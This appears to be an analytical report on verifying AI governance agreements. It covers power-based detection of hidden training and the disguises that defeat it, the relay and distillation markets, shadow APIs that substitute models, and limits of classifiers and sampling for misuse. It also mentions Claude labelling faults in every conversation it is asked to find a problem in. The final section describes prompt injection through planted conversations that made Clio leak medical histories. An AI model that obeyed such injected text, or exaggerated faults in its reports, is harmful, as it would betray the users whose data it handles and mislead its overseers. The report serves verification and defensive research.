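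The inspector can test for this by running some known training and checking that the detector flags it. One of Kimpson's silent failures came from including idle time when setting the threshold but not when fitting the algorithm. The detector then missed all 188 hidden episodes, but the test would have exposed the problem because the detector also flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. Testing with ordinary training would not have exposed the failure after the 90-second corruption, when the detector still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the disguised run. The known training therefore has to be disguised in a similar way to the training the inspector is worried about.

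The safest remedy is for inspectors to control the chip while they make the reference recording. They would also have to record on several days, because a detector using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the text generation recorded on other days. The reference would need to cover every kind of declared work, because when Kimpson left prompt reading out of it, the detector flagged all prompt reading. A commercial site that serves several models and changes its software often could need new recordings all the time, and Kimpson did not test how the burden grows.

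This need for access fits *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI expected that identifying work from power measurements alone would be difficult against a well-resourced state, but that temporary access to the code would help by giving inspectors correctly labelled examples.

### Classifiers and disguised training

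The more common approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples of both permitted and forbidden work. In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion. Two studies have since done so.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to tell training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips report, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It was 98.2% accurate in 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Rahman and Tajdari then alternated between finding ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to recognise them.

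In the last round, the attacker could study the classifier's inner workings. One program ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. Attacks from this round evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After the researchers retrained it on some of these attacks, it caught 43% to 87% of those not used in the retraining. All these results depend on chip readings that the developer cannot forge, and Rahman and Tajdari say preventing forgery would require new security features in the hardware.

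Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that requirement with an external sensor on one H200. Their main dataset holds 930 five-second recordings of 25 kinds of non-AI work and 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power while the program updates the model's weights, because the chip then spends most of its time moving data.

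The researchers also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. A classifier trained on three of them detected the fourth at least 99% of the time, except when the fourth was diluted low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, in short bursts between long stretches of inference. Detection then fell to between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power during an update raised it to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this disguise, so it may work less well against new ones.

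Kimpson did not test diluted low-rank adaptation, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector, so the 99.9% result does not prove that a test fitted to declared work beats a classifier on the hardest cases. Such a test does avoid one weakness of classifiers, which is that they could misjudge any work their examples do not cover. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier and ran them on the new recordings. The version that had learned from disguised training flagged every window of declared prompt reading as training, and the other missed one of the hidden training runs entirely. However, the rebuilt classifiers were somewhat less accurate than the originals even on the original recordings.

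### One meter for a whole site

Putting a sensor on every chip would take 200,000 sensors at the hypothetical site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether a single meter on the building's supply could detect a large training run. When many chips train a model together, they all calculate and then all exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls at the same rate. Inference doesn't produce this regular pattern because requests start and finish at different times.

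The rhythm drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so the method follows it from one moment to the next. It divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame, and looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = average over frames of (strength at the chosen frequency − penalty for changing frequency)

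A real training rhythm scores well because it is strong and drifts slowly. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detection rate of a simpler test, which looks for a fixed frequency, fell from 98% to 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately. The method needs at least two meter readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

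The only disguise that worked against the method was extreme variation in the amount of work in each training step. At its strongest, this hid up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

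All the power data came from a simulation. A battery large enough to smooth the site's entire load would erase the rhythm, and other work with a regular cycle could produce a similar one. The method also suits a site where training dominates. In the main simulations, the hidden run accounted for 90% of the AI work's peak power, and the smallest share tested was 20%. The 10,000 unexplained chips at the invented site are only 5% of the total, and the site's declared training would add its own rhythm.

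### The type of work and the amount

A current sensor can detect five seconds of hidden training, even though a perfect power meter could miss the use of most of a chip's capacity. The results differ because β depends only on total energy, which the developer can hold steady by making its declared work use less energy. Kimpson's detector is designed to use only the pattern of the current, not its strength, and hidden training can change that pattern without changing total energy.

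By contrast, the detector could miss extra inference indefinitely. If a developer generates twice as much text as it declares, using the same model in the same way, each five-second window could look exactly like declared work.

Measuring both total energy and the pattern of the current should help in some cases. The cheating runs on the A100 only had to match an honest run's total energy, and they replaced idle time with 8-bit calculations that would probably have changed the pattern of the current. Nobody has yet tried to build a schedule that passes both tests. But if the developer adds undeclared requests to a busy chip's batches, the pattern may not change, and the extra energy may fall within the range an honest run could use.

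The experiments with sensors and chip readings all treat training as the forbidden activity, but a developer's own agents, like its customers, mostly use the model for inference. Kimpson's used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by frontier standards. The experiments therefore offer little evidence about whether an inspector could measure undeclared inference on a large model spread over many chips, which is a serious gap for verifying internal deployment.

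### Permitted and forbidden questions look alike

Suppose a general-purpose model is allowed to answer questions about sport but not to help anyone break into a computer network. One user asks why a referee disallowed a goal, and another asks how to get past a company's firewall. If the prompts and answers are of similar length, the chip loads the same weights and performs the same sequence of calculations for both. The numbers in the calculations differ, which slightly changes the energy per operation, but they also differ between any two questions about sport.

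The same applies to physical limits on what chips can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests restricting the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could still send out text but could not exchange data fast enough for a large training run. The answer about the firewall and the answer about the goal are both text, so such a connection would let both through.

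Physical signals sometimes carry traces of content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from which parts of a mixture-of-experts model each token used. None of the tests described here tried to distinguish topics. A sensor precise enough to do so might also let the inspector read customers' private requests, which the sealed audit room is supposed to prevent.

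## Field observations: who is behind the accounts?

Replay, boundary fingerprints and power readings give the same result no matter who sent the request. To check a claim about access, an inspector has to examine what the developer knows about its customers and what outsiders have seen of the trade in accounts.

### What an access claim rests on

A developer decides who may use its model from a handful of facts about each account, and each of them leaves something open:

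| Check | What the developer records | What may still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Account | An email address or phone number, and a key or password | Somebody else may hold the key |
| Payment | Card or bank details | The payer may be buying for others |
| Location | The network address of the connection | The connection may pass through a server in another country |
| Ownership | The customer's company and its declared parent | The true owner may be hidden, or may change after approval |
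| Identity | An ID document and a live photograph | The person shown may hand the account to someone else |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses every kind of check in the table. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it does not sell commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so it has to know both where a customer is and who owns it. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) explains that new users need a phone number and a credit card from outside China. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that some new users would also have to show a government ID and take a live selfie, according to the identity company Okta.

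Developers add stricter checks for their most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI does this with its Daybreak tiers. Anthropic limits its cybersecurity model Mythos to participants in Project Glasswing and offers the public some of Mythos's abilities in a model called Fable, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American* (2026).

A small tier is much easier to inspect than a public service. An inspector could pick 300 of the invented site's 5,000 approved organisations at random, find their contact details independently, and ask each one whether it applied for access and who holds its keys. If all 300 gave satisfactory answers, the 3/n rule used for traffic samples would put the share of false registrations below about 1%, or 50 organisations. If the ceiling were divided equally among all approved organisations, those 50 could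 still use 200 billion tokens a day.

Even a perfect registration check establishes who is behind an account only on the day of the check. An organisation that passed every check in January may be sharing its API key with a stranger in March, and the usage log would not reveal this because it would show only the key.

When customers buy through a cloud platform, the platform company keeps part of the log. It typically signs the contract, takes the payment and sees where the connection comes from, while the developer may see little more than a customer number. If a developer sells through three platforms, the inspector needs the cooperation of all three platform companies as well as the developer.

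### 16 million exchanges from 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, and developers often do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic identified the companies partly from metadata, the information that accompanies a request apart from its text.

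| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

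The average is about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic does not say what period this covers, but a programmer whose agent calls the model at every step of a task could reach that number within days. A limit low enough to stop an account with average use would also stop many honest customers.

Use per account varied widely around the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so if there were fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. Usage limits per account might have caught some of these, but Moonshot used several types of account, which Anthropic says made them harder to recognise as one operation.

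Anthropic also describes a single relay network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, but does not say how many of these were among the 24,000. The network mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers and replaced each banned account with a new one.

The three alleged campaigns would need far fewer accounts at the invented site. At 2,000 output tokens per exchange, their 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, which an average approved organisation there could use in eight days. One dishonest customer could therefore generate all this traffic without exceeding its normal share.

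Some of Anthropic's evidence is persuasive. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the accounts it attributes to MiniMax moved nearly half their traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which suggests that someone was coordinating them. But a relay that changed its default model could cause a similar jump. The metadata that led to named researchers would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published it.

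Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the same post to argue for American export controls on chips. Outsiders can check its arithmetic, but they can't verify its claims about who was behind the accounts. Anthropic says other companies in the industry confirmed some of the findings, but it does not name them.

### Government accusations and the replies

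In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation, describing "industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign actors, chiefly in China (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (8 September 2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies accused the six of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. They also alleged that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent for its own software development, which would mean that some of the forbidden use was ordinary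 work rather than distillation.

The agencies may have intelligence that private companies lack, but the advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without providing account records that an outsider could check. At least one detail is wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until late September 2025. The error doesn't refute the accusation, but it means an inspector could not assume that every detail in the advisory is correct.

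Neither Anthropic's post nor Engadget's report on the advisory includes a reply from any of the accused companies. An inspector without access to both sides' records would have to treat the attribution to particular companies as an allegation.

The clearest admission concerns an American company. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI, to using OpenAI's output to train models at his company xAI. Musk had no obvious reason to invent this. A ban on Chinese customers would not have prevented it, because xAI is in a permitted country.

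### Relays seen from the network

The network-security company Team Cymru searched for relays, which Chinese users call transfer stations, without using any provider's logs. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and later more than 80,000. Two publicly available programs ran nearly all of the first 10,867. The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so blocking one company's addresses would achieve little.

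Team Cymru also measured the traffic through one cluster of 304 relays in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to the cluster and downloaded more than 7. The researchers saw seventeen relays send about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic, less than 1% of what the users uploaded to the cluster, and receive about 1.4 gigabytes back. The rest of the uploads may have gone to other models or reached Anthropic by routes that Team Cymru couldn't see.

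Uploads to Anthropic were 58 times as large as downloads, which Team Cymru considers consistent with large-scale automated querying. The ratio could equally come from programmers using coding agents, which often send long files and the whole conversation with each step and get back a few lines. Somebody collecting long answers to train a model would probably download a larger share. Team Cymru could not see any prompts or answers and did not claim to have confirmed distillation.

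The number of servers is also a poor measure of the number of users, because one relay may serve a single programmer and another thousands of customers. Team Cymru sells network intelligence, so it benefits from interest in the problem, but it has given the relays' addresses to the affected providers, who can compare them with their own logs.

The evidence that the market exists is much stronger than the evidence for the accusations against particular companies. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, found relays advertised openly on shopping and messaging platforms. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State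 Security has warned developers that relays could leak or trade their data. The ministry had no incentive to support an American accusation, so its warning is good evidence that Chinese developers use these services.

Qian argues that the White House and Anthropic misunderstand the market by treating relays as something a few AI laboratories built to copy American models. Most of the users she describes are students, professors, programmers and hobbyists who want better tools than they can buy legally. If she is right, an inspector who counted all relay traffic as distillation would greatly overestimate how much distillation takes place.

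Prices give another clue to how relays obtain access. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracked 49 relays and found one with a median discount of 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. A relay that paid list price could not sell at that rate for long.

Tom's Hardware summarises Qian's explanation: stolen credentials, cheaper models sold under a better model's name, and the resale of customers' prompts as training data. The American agencies add that companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. A provider's log may show a stolen key suddenly connecting from an unfamiliar address, or a shared subscription running at its limit day and night. A relay that secretly uses a different model sends no requests to the provider whose model it advertises, so that provider's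 log would not show it.

### Paying for one model and getting another

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how often customers get the model they pay for. They identified 17 unofficial services, which they call shadow APIs, in the code behind 187 research papers. They chose three for closer study, bought access to eight models from each, and tested the resulting 24 endpoints between September and December 2025.

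Their main test sends each endpoint a set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints resembled a model other than the advertised one, and another three matched the right model unusually poorly. When the researchers ran the test on endpoints they had built with known models, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so false alarms are unlikely to explain all eleven mismatches.

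The eleven cases vary in seriousness. Four resembled a small model from another developer. Two of these were endpoints sold as GPT-5 that resembled GLM-4-9B, a model with 9 billion weights. The other seven resembled a model related to the advertised one, and a few of those related models were larger or newer.

A service could pass the matching test and still give worse answers. All three services passed for Gemini-2.5-flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through theirs. The researchers suspect that the services had turned off or shortened the model's reasoning to save money. Replay could test for substitution more directly, but only a party with the model's weights could run it.

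This is the easiest of these field observations for outsiders to repeat. The researchers, most of them at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, compared the services with official ones and published their code. But they warn against applying the result to the other 14 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time they wrote.

The study implies that an inspector cannot use a relay's sales to measure how much its customers use a restricted model, because the requests of some customers who believe they have bought GPT-5 may never have reached OpenAI.

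### Linking accounts across providers

No single provider may see enough of a relay's traffic to recognise it. The American agencies describe systems that spread requests across developers, cloud platforms and resellers, and switch routes automatically when one is blocked. They recommend comparing activity across companies. Indicators listed in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) include round-the-clock use, coordinated accounts and sudden changes in metadata. An inspector with logs from several providers could use traces like these:

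| Trace | Accounts it could link | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Those that share a card or cryptocurrency wallet | One employer pays for many staff |
| Timing | Those that start, stop or change models together | Scheduled jobs, or the release of a new model |
| Shared prompts | Those that send variants of the same text | A popular program adds the same instructions to every request |
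| Network address | Those behind a known relay | A university sends all its traffic through one address |
| Constant use | Those that many people or programs share | An agent works overnight |
| Traffic ratio | Those that appear to run similar software | Many programmers use the same coding tool |

The handover between providers is especially useful because neither provider can see it alone. If 500 accounts at one company stop sending prompts when it bans a relay, and 500 accounts at a second company start sending the same prompts minutes later, the same operator probably controls both groups.

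One matching trace is not enough to link two accounts. Among 24,000 accounts there are about 288 million pairs, so even if a trace matched only one unrelated pair in a million, an inspector would find about 288 false links. Requiring a match on two independent traces, each of which matches one unrelated pair in 10,000, would reduce that to about three. But traces are often not independent, because colleagues at one company tend to share a payment card, an office address and working hours.

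Providers would be reluctant to give competitors their customer records. An automated inspector in a sealed room could compare the logs and release only the groups of accounts it flagged as linked. The records would need comparable fields, though, and there would be no prompts to compare for customers with Zero Data Retention.

Payments could also provide evidence that the logs don't contain. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) describes the use of cryptocurrency in the relay market. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing such payments, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Most cryptocurrencies record transfers on a public ledger, so an investigator can sometimes trace a payment to an exchange that has checked its customer's identity.

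Even with every provider's logs, the inspector could usually trace requests only as far as the relay. The customers' names are in the relay's own records. According to Markovic, the latest relay software includes user accounts, individual billing and a way to audit prompts, which means many operators could know who sent each request. But they have little reason to help a foreign inspector. A treaty that included China could oblige its authorities to obtain those records, although the names in them might be false as well.

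The agencies suggest that providers quietly route suspected operators to weaker models or alter their answers, which would make an inspector's work harder. If the log still listed the original model, replay would fail even though the provider had a good reason for the change. A dishonest developer could then blame any false record on its defences against distillation. To prevent this, the provider would have to log each substitution when it happens, where the customer can't see it.

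### The cost of stricter identity checks

The agencies recommend stricter checks, which would make it harder to open thousands of false accounts. The objection is that these checks collect sensitive data from everyone and mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. A student who wants help with homework would have to trust a company with a passport scan and an image of her face.

Qian's findings strengthen the objection. She describes how checks on location, phone number, payment card and now face each created a market for ways around them. Some sellers collect biometric data from people who are often already disadvantaged. A stricter check can therefore harm people who have never used the model, while determined buyers still get access by paying more.

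Location checks also affect permitted users. Okta reports that Anthropic had developed a way to detect account abuse in Asian time zones but planned to remove it because it had developed other methods. A time zone alone is weak evidence because China shares its time zone with Singapore and Taiwan. Zhang and colleagues do not treat the use of unofficial services as misconduct in itself. They say many researchers use these services because official ones are expensive or unavailable to them.

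The usual reply is that checks can depend on the risk. A provider could ask little of someone who uses an ordinary model at ordinary volumes, and keep thorough checks for restricted models or for subscriptions with the throughput of a large company. It could also have an outside firm inspect the documents and report only whether the person passed. Zhang and colleagues suggest cheaper access for academics and joint projects in which colleagues in a permitted country run the queries, which would reduce demand for relays.

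This reply is convincing for a tier like Daybreak Red, where the applicants are organisations that expect to sign contracts. It is less convincing for a service with millions of users, because a relay can keep each account below the volume that triggers a check. For a mass-market model, probably no acceptable amount of identity checking could establish that there are no users in country X.

### Whether the developer knew

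When users resell access to a model through a relay, the developer's claim about who has access is false, even if the developer didn't know. An inspector would have to determine whether the users deceived the developer, or whether the developer noticed the resale and let it continue, or arranged it.

Resale can be legitimate. Zhang and colleagues don't count a service as a shadow API if it documents how requests reach the model. They also look for a registered company and corporate invoices. A developer could list such resellers in its declaration. OpenAI's Daybreak terms prohibit resale, so any relay there would put at least the customer in breach.

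A developer's incentive to close a relay depends on how the relay pays. A shared subscription that runs at its limit all day may cost the developer more in computing than it earns, which gives the developer a reason to close it. A relay that pays full price for every token is a good customer, and a developer short of revenue might prefer not to ask who the relay's users are.

A developer's response to a warning is better evidence of whether it tolerated the accounts than its motive is. Team Cymru gave the affected providers a list of relay addresses, so an inspector could compare when a provider received the list with when it investigated and closed the accounts. Some delay would be reasonable, because relays mix forbidden traffic with other customers' requests and use new addresses. But if the same addresses kept sending large volumes of traffic for months and nobody at the company opened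 an investigation, it would be more likely that the company was tolerating the accounts.

An arrangement between the company and an intermediary should leave traces inside the company that fraud by outsiders would not. One employee may have approved hundreds of accounts on the same afternoon, or exempted them from the usual limits. The intermediary may have a special price, a commission or a contract. Most of this evidence would be in sales records, approval systems and staff correspondence, so an inspector who asked only for usage logs would not see it.

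## Content analysis: what was the model used for?

Purpose is the hardest of the four claims to verify. The evidence includes the user's prompts, the model's answers, and circumstances that appear in neither. The analyst's request to find flaws in a piece of code is routine defensive work if the employer owns the code, but it may be the first step of a break-in if someone else owns it.

Google DeepMind built detectors for cyber misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones, and somewhat resemble ordinary programming requests, which are more common still. A detector strict enough to catch most attackers will therefore tend to flag defenders too.

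### Sorting conversations without a human reader

Developers already classify use on a large scale. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with Claude. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants done, while leaving out private details. The system uses embeddings to group similar answers, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Finally, the system drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes summaries that still contain private information.

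To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. It is also cheap, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

Anthropic staff have used Clio to find misuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts were working together to ask for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though none of their conversations broke the company's rules on its own. Staff also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

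For these investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. An inspector would need similar access, because the privacy-protecting version removes small groups, and a rare prohibited use would be in one of those. Tamkin and colleagues say that even with full access, Clio cannot establish a user's intentions, prove that a kind of use never happened, or reliably find a single extreme case.

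### How well people and models agree

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT, shows which questions a model can answer from the text of conversations. The study sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Software removed personal details. GPT-5-mini, a small model, assigned most of the labels using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the researchers saw only the labels.

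They tested the method on 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, which three members of staff also labelled. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

Here A is the share of messages on which two readers agree, and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

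| Question about the message | κ between two people | κ between the model and the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Is it related to work? | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Is the user asking, doing or expressing something? | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| What is the topic? | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Was the user satisfied? | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The comparison slightly overstates the model's performance, because a majority of three people is steadier than one person's opinion. Still, the model did well on the first two questions. For the last one, OpenAI used the larger GPT-5, and neither it nor the people could reliably tell from the text what the user felt. Intent to attack or defend is also a state of mind, so an inspector should expect similar trouble judging it, although the study did not test this.

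Percentages also depend on what the researchers count. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, while an earlier Anthropic study found 33% for Claude. The two services have different users, and the Anthropic study counted only conversations that might relate to an occupation. A declaration that 99% of use is defensive would mean little until the parties agreed on what falls in the other 1% and whether to count messages, conversations or tokens.

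### The pilot with outside researchers

The closest working precedent for an automated inspector is a pilot that Anthropic ran in 2026 with Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each wrote their own questions, which Claude answered for about 250,000 conversations per group. The researchers received only categories and counts.

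The results were sensitive to how the researchers worded their questions, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative writing.

Claude also tended to find fault. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however small. The summary of a group may describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice." The appendix advises against using such groups to measure how common a harm is, and notes that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to topics. To measure what share of use was prohibited, an inspector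 would need to test accuracy on that question separately.

Anthropic ran the software on its own servers, and its staff reviewed every group before release. In each study they redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups, which covered 3% to 4.3% of the conversations. Some of these groups described how users had bypassed Anthropic's safeguards. Redaction and removal are reasonable precautions in research, but an inspector could not let a developer withhold 4% of the evidence about its own compliance.

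### Error rates of misuse classifiers

Misuse classifiers judge individual exchanges and can block an answer while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) reported that Anthropic's classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the rate to 0.05% in a trial on live traffic.

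The newer system has two stages. A linear probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's activations, screens every exchange using very little compute. Only the exchanges it flags as suspicious go to a second classifier that uses more compute, so the first stage can have many false alarms. The system also judges each answer together with the question, because either may look harmless alone.

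Kramár and colleagues use a similar arrangement to detect cyber misuse. A probe classifies the clear cases, and a language model reads the roughly 8% that remain unclear. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the size of the improvement was uncertain. It did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the detector.

The 0.05% figure does not necessarily apply to Daybreak customers. Anthropic's classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about in detail, while security customers routinely discuss attacks. The figure also counts every flag, correct or not, and does not measure how much misuse in live traffic went unflagged.

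### A million false alarms a day

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day. This is realistic for a large service, since people sent about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. Suppose also that one conversation in 100,000 is prohibited, and that the classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

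| Type of conversation | Number per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Permitted | 999,990,000 | about 1,000,000 |

The share of flags that are correct follows from Bayes' theorem:

correct share = sp ÷ [sp + f(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of conversations that are prohibited, s is the share of prohibited conversations that the classifier catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. The result is 0.94%, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If a person needed five minutes to review each flag, the service would need about 10,500 reviewers working eight hours a day. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 100 times lower.

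A second classifier could check the flags. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 9,000 true flags and 1,000 false ones would remain. But classifiers often misclassify the same material. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. If the second classifier cleared only 90% of the false flags, 100,000 of them would remain.

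Grouping flags by account helps detect repeated misuse. An honest account with 1,000 conversations a day would receive one false flag on average, while an account with 50 prohibited conversations among its 1,000 would receive about 48 true ones. If the million accounts at this service were all honest and false flags fell at random, about one account every nine days would receive ten or more flags in a day. Grouping works badly for security firms, because their ordinary work may trigger the same false alarm hundreds of times.

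### A random sample would usually contain no misuse

An inspector could reduce the number of flags by checking only a random sample of conversations each day. But a sample of 10,000 from the same service would contain only 0.1 prohibited conversations on average, so on about nine days out of ten it would contain none. The classifier would still raise about ten false alarms a day, so on most days every flag would be wrong.

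Suppose instead that the inspector can recognise every prohibited conversation and finds none in a sample of 10,000. By the 3/n rule, the prohibited share is then below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. At a billion conversations a day, that still allows up to 300,000 prohibited ones, 30 times the number assumed here. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the inspector would need to find none in a sample of 300,000 conversations.

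A limit on the fraction of conversations that break the rules is also a poor measure of harm. One conversation that helps somebody shut down a hospital's network could do more damage than 10,000 minor breaches. A random sample would have to include 950 million of the day's billion conversations to have a 95% chance of including that one.

Random sampling therefore suits a claim such as "at least 99.9% of use is defensive". Checking that nobody used the model for a particular attack requires screening all the traffic, and even that would miss one prohibited conversation in 20 at the assumed error rate.

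### Questions and verdicts in the sealed room

To judge purpose, an automated inspector should have the request and answer used in replay, the rest of the session, the account's related requests, the customer's declared purpose, and the rules in force when the request was made. For a security customer, the most useful addition would be a list of systems the customer may test, because it is easier to check whether a request concerns a listed system than whether the request is "defensive". The list could be false, so somebody outside the room would have to confirm a sample of the permissions with the systems' owners.

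The parties would agree on the categories beforehand and label a set of example conversations together. If their experts could not agree on the examples, the rule would be too vague for a machine to apply. The parties should use at least three labels: permitted, prohibited and cannot tell. Without the third, the inspector would have to guess the purpose of every ambiguous conversation, a mistake Anthropic warned its research partners about.

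The format of the verdict determines how much it can leak. Separate labels for 10,000 records could carry about 2 kilobytes. If the room releases only the total for each of the three labels, there are about 50 million possible results, so the verdict can carry less than 26 bits.

Even one yes-or-no answer can be sensitive if the inspector chooses the record and the question. Twenty such answers about one conversation can identify one possibility among a million, such as a company's name. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often the inspector can return to the same record.

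Small totals can also reveal something about individuals. Anthropic gives an example in which 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium frustration. Anyone who sees those numbers can work out that the remaining conversation belongs to the hidden third category. The usual remedy is to withhold small totals, but a treaty inspector may care most about a category that contains only one conversation.

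### Instructions planted in the logs

An automated inspector reads text written by the people it is checking. Language models sometimes treat instructions in a document as if they came from their operator, a weakness called prompt injection. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether prompt injection could defeat Clio's privacy protections. The researchers ran a local copy of Clio on public conversations and added artificial medical chats as targets.

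The researchers assumed that an attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. These planted conversations made Clio reveal the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The attacker's confident answers were almost always correct, and the AI privacy check missed major leaks. The attack succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations.

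Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult in practice. An outsider would not know the study's questions or dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic. A privacy laboratory at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the pilot's published results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover an attacker who helps to design a study, or knows somebody who does, and that malicious groups can already create large amounts of traffic.

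Anthropic's defence is plausible for occasional research but weaker for treaty inspections, which would happen regularly under rules that both sides know. The developer also runs the service and could insert any text into its traffic.

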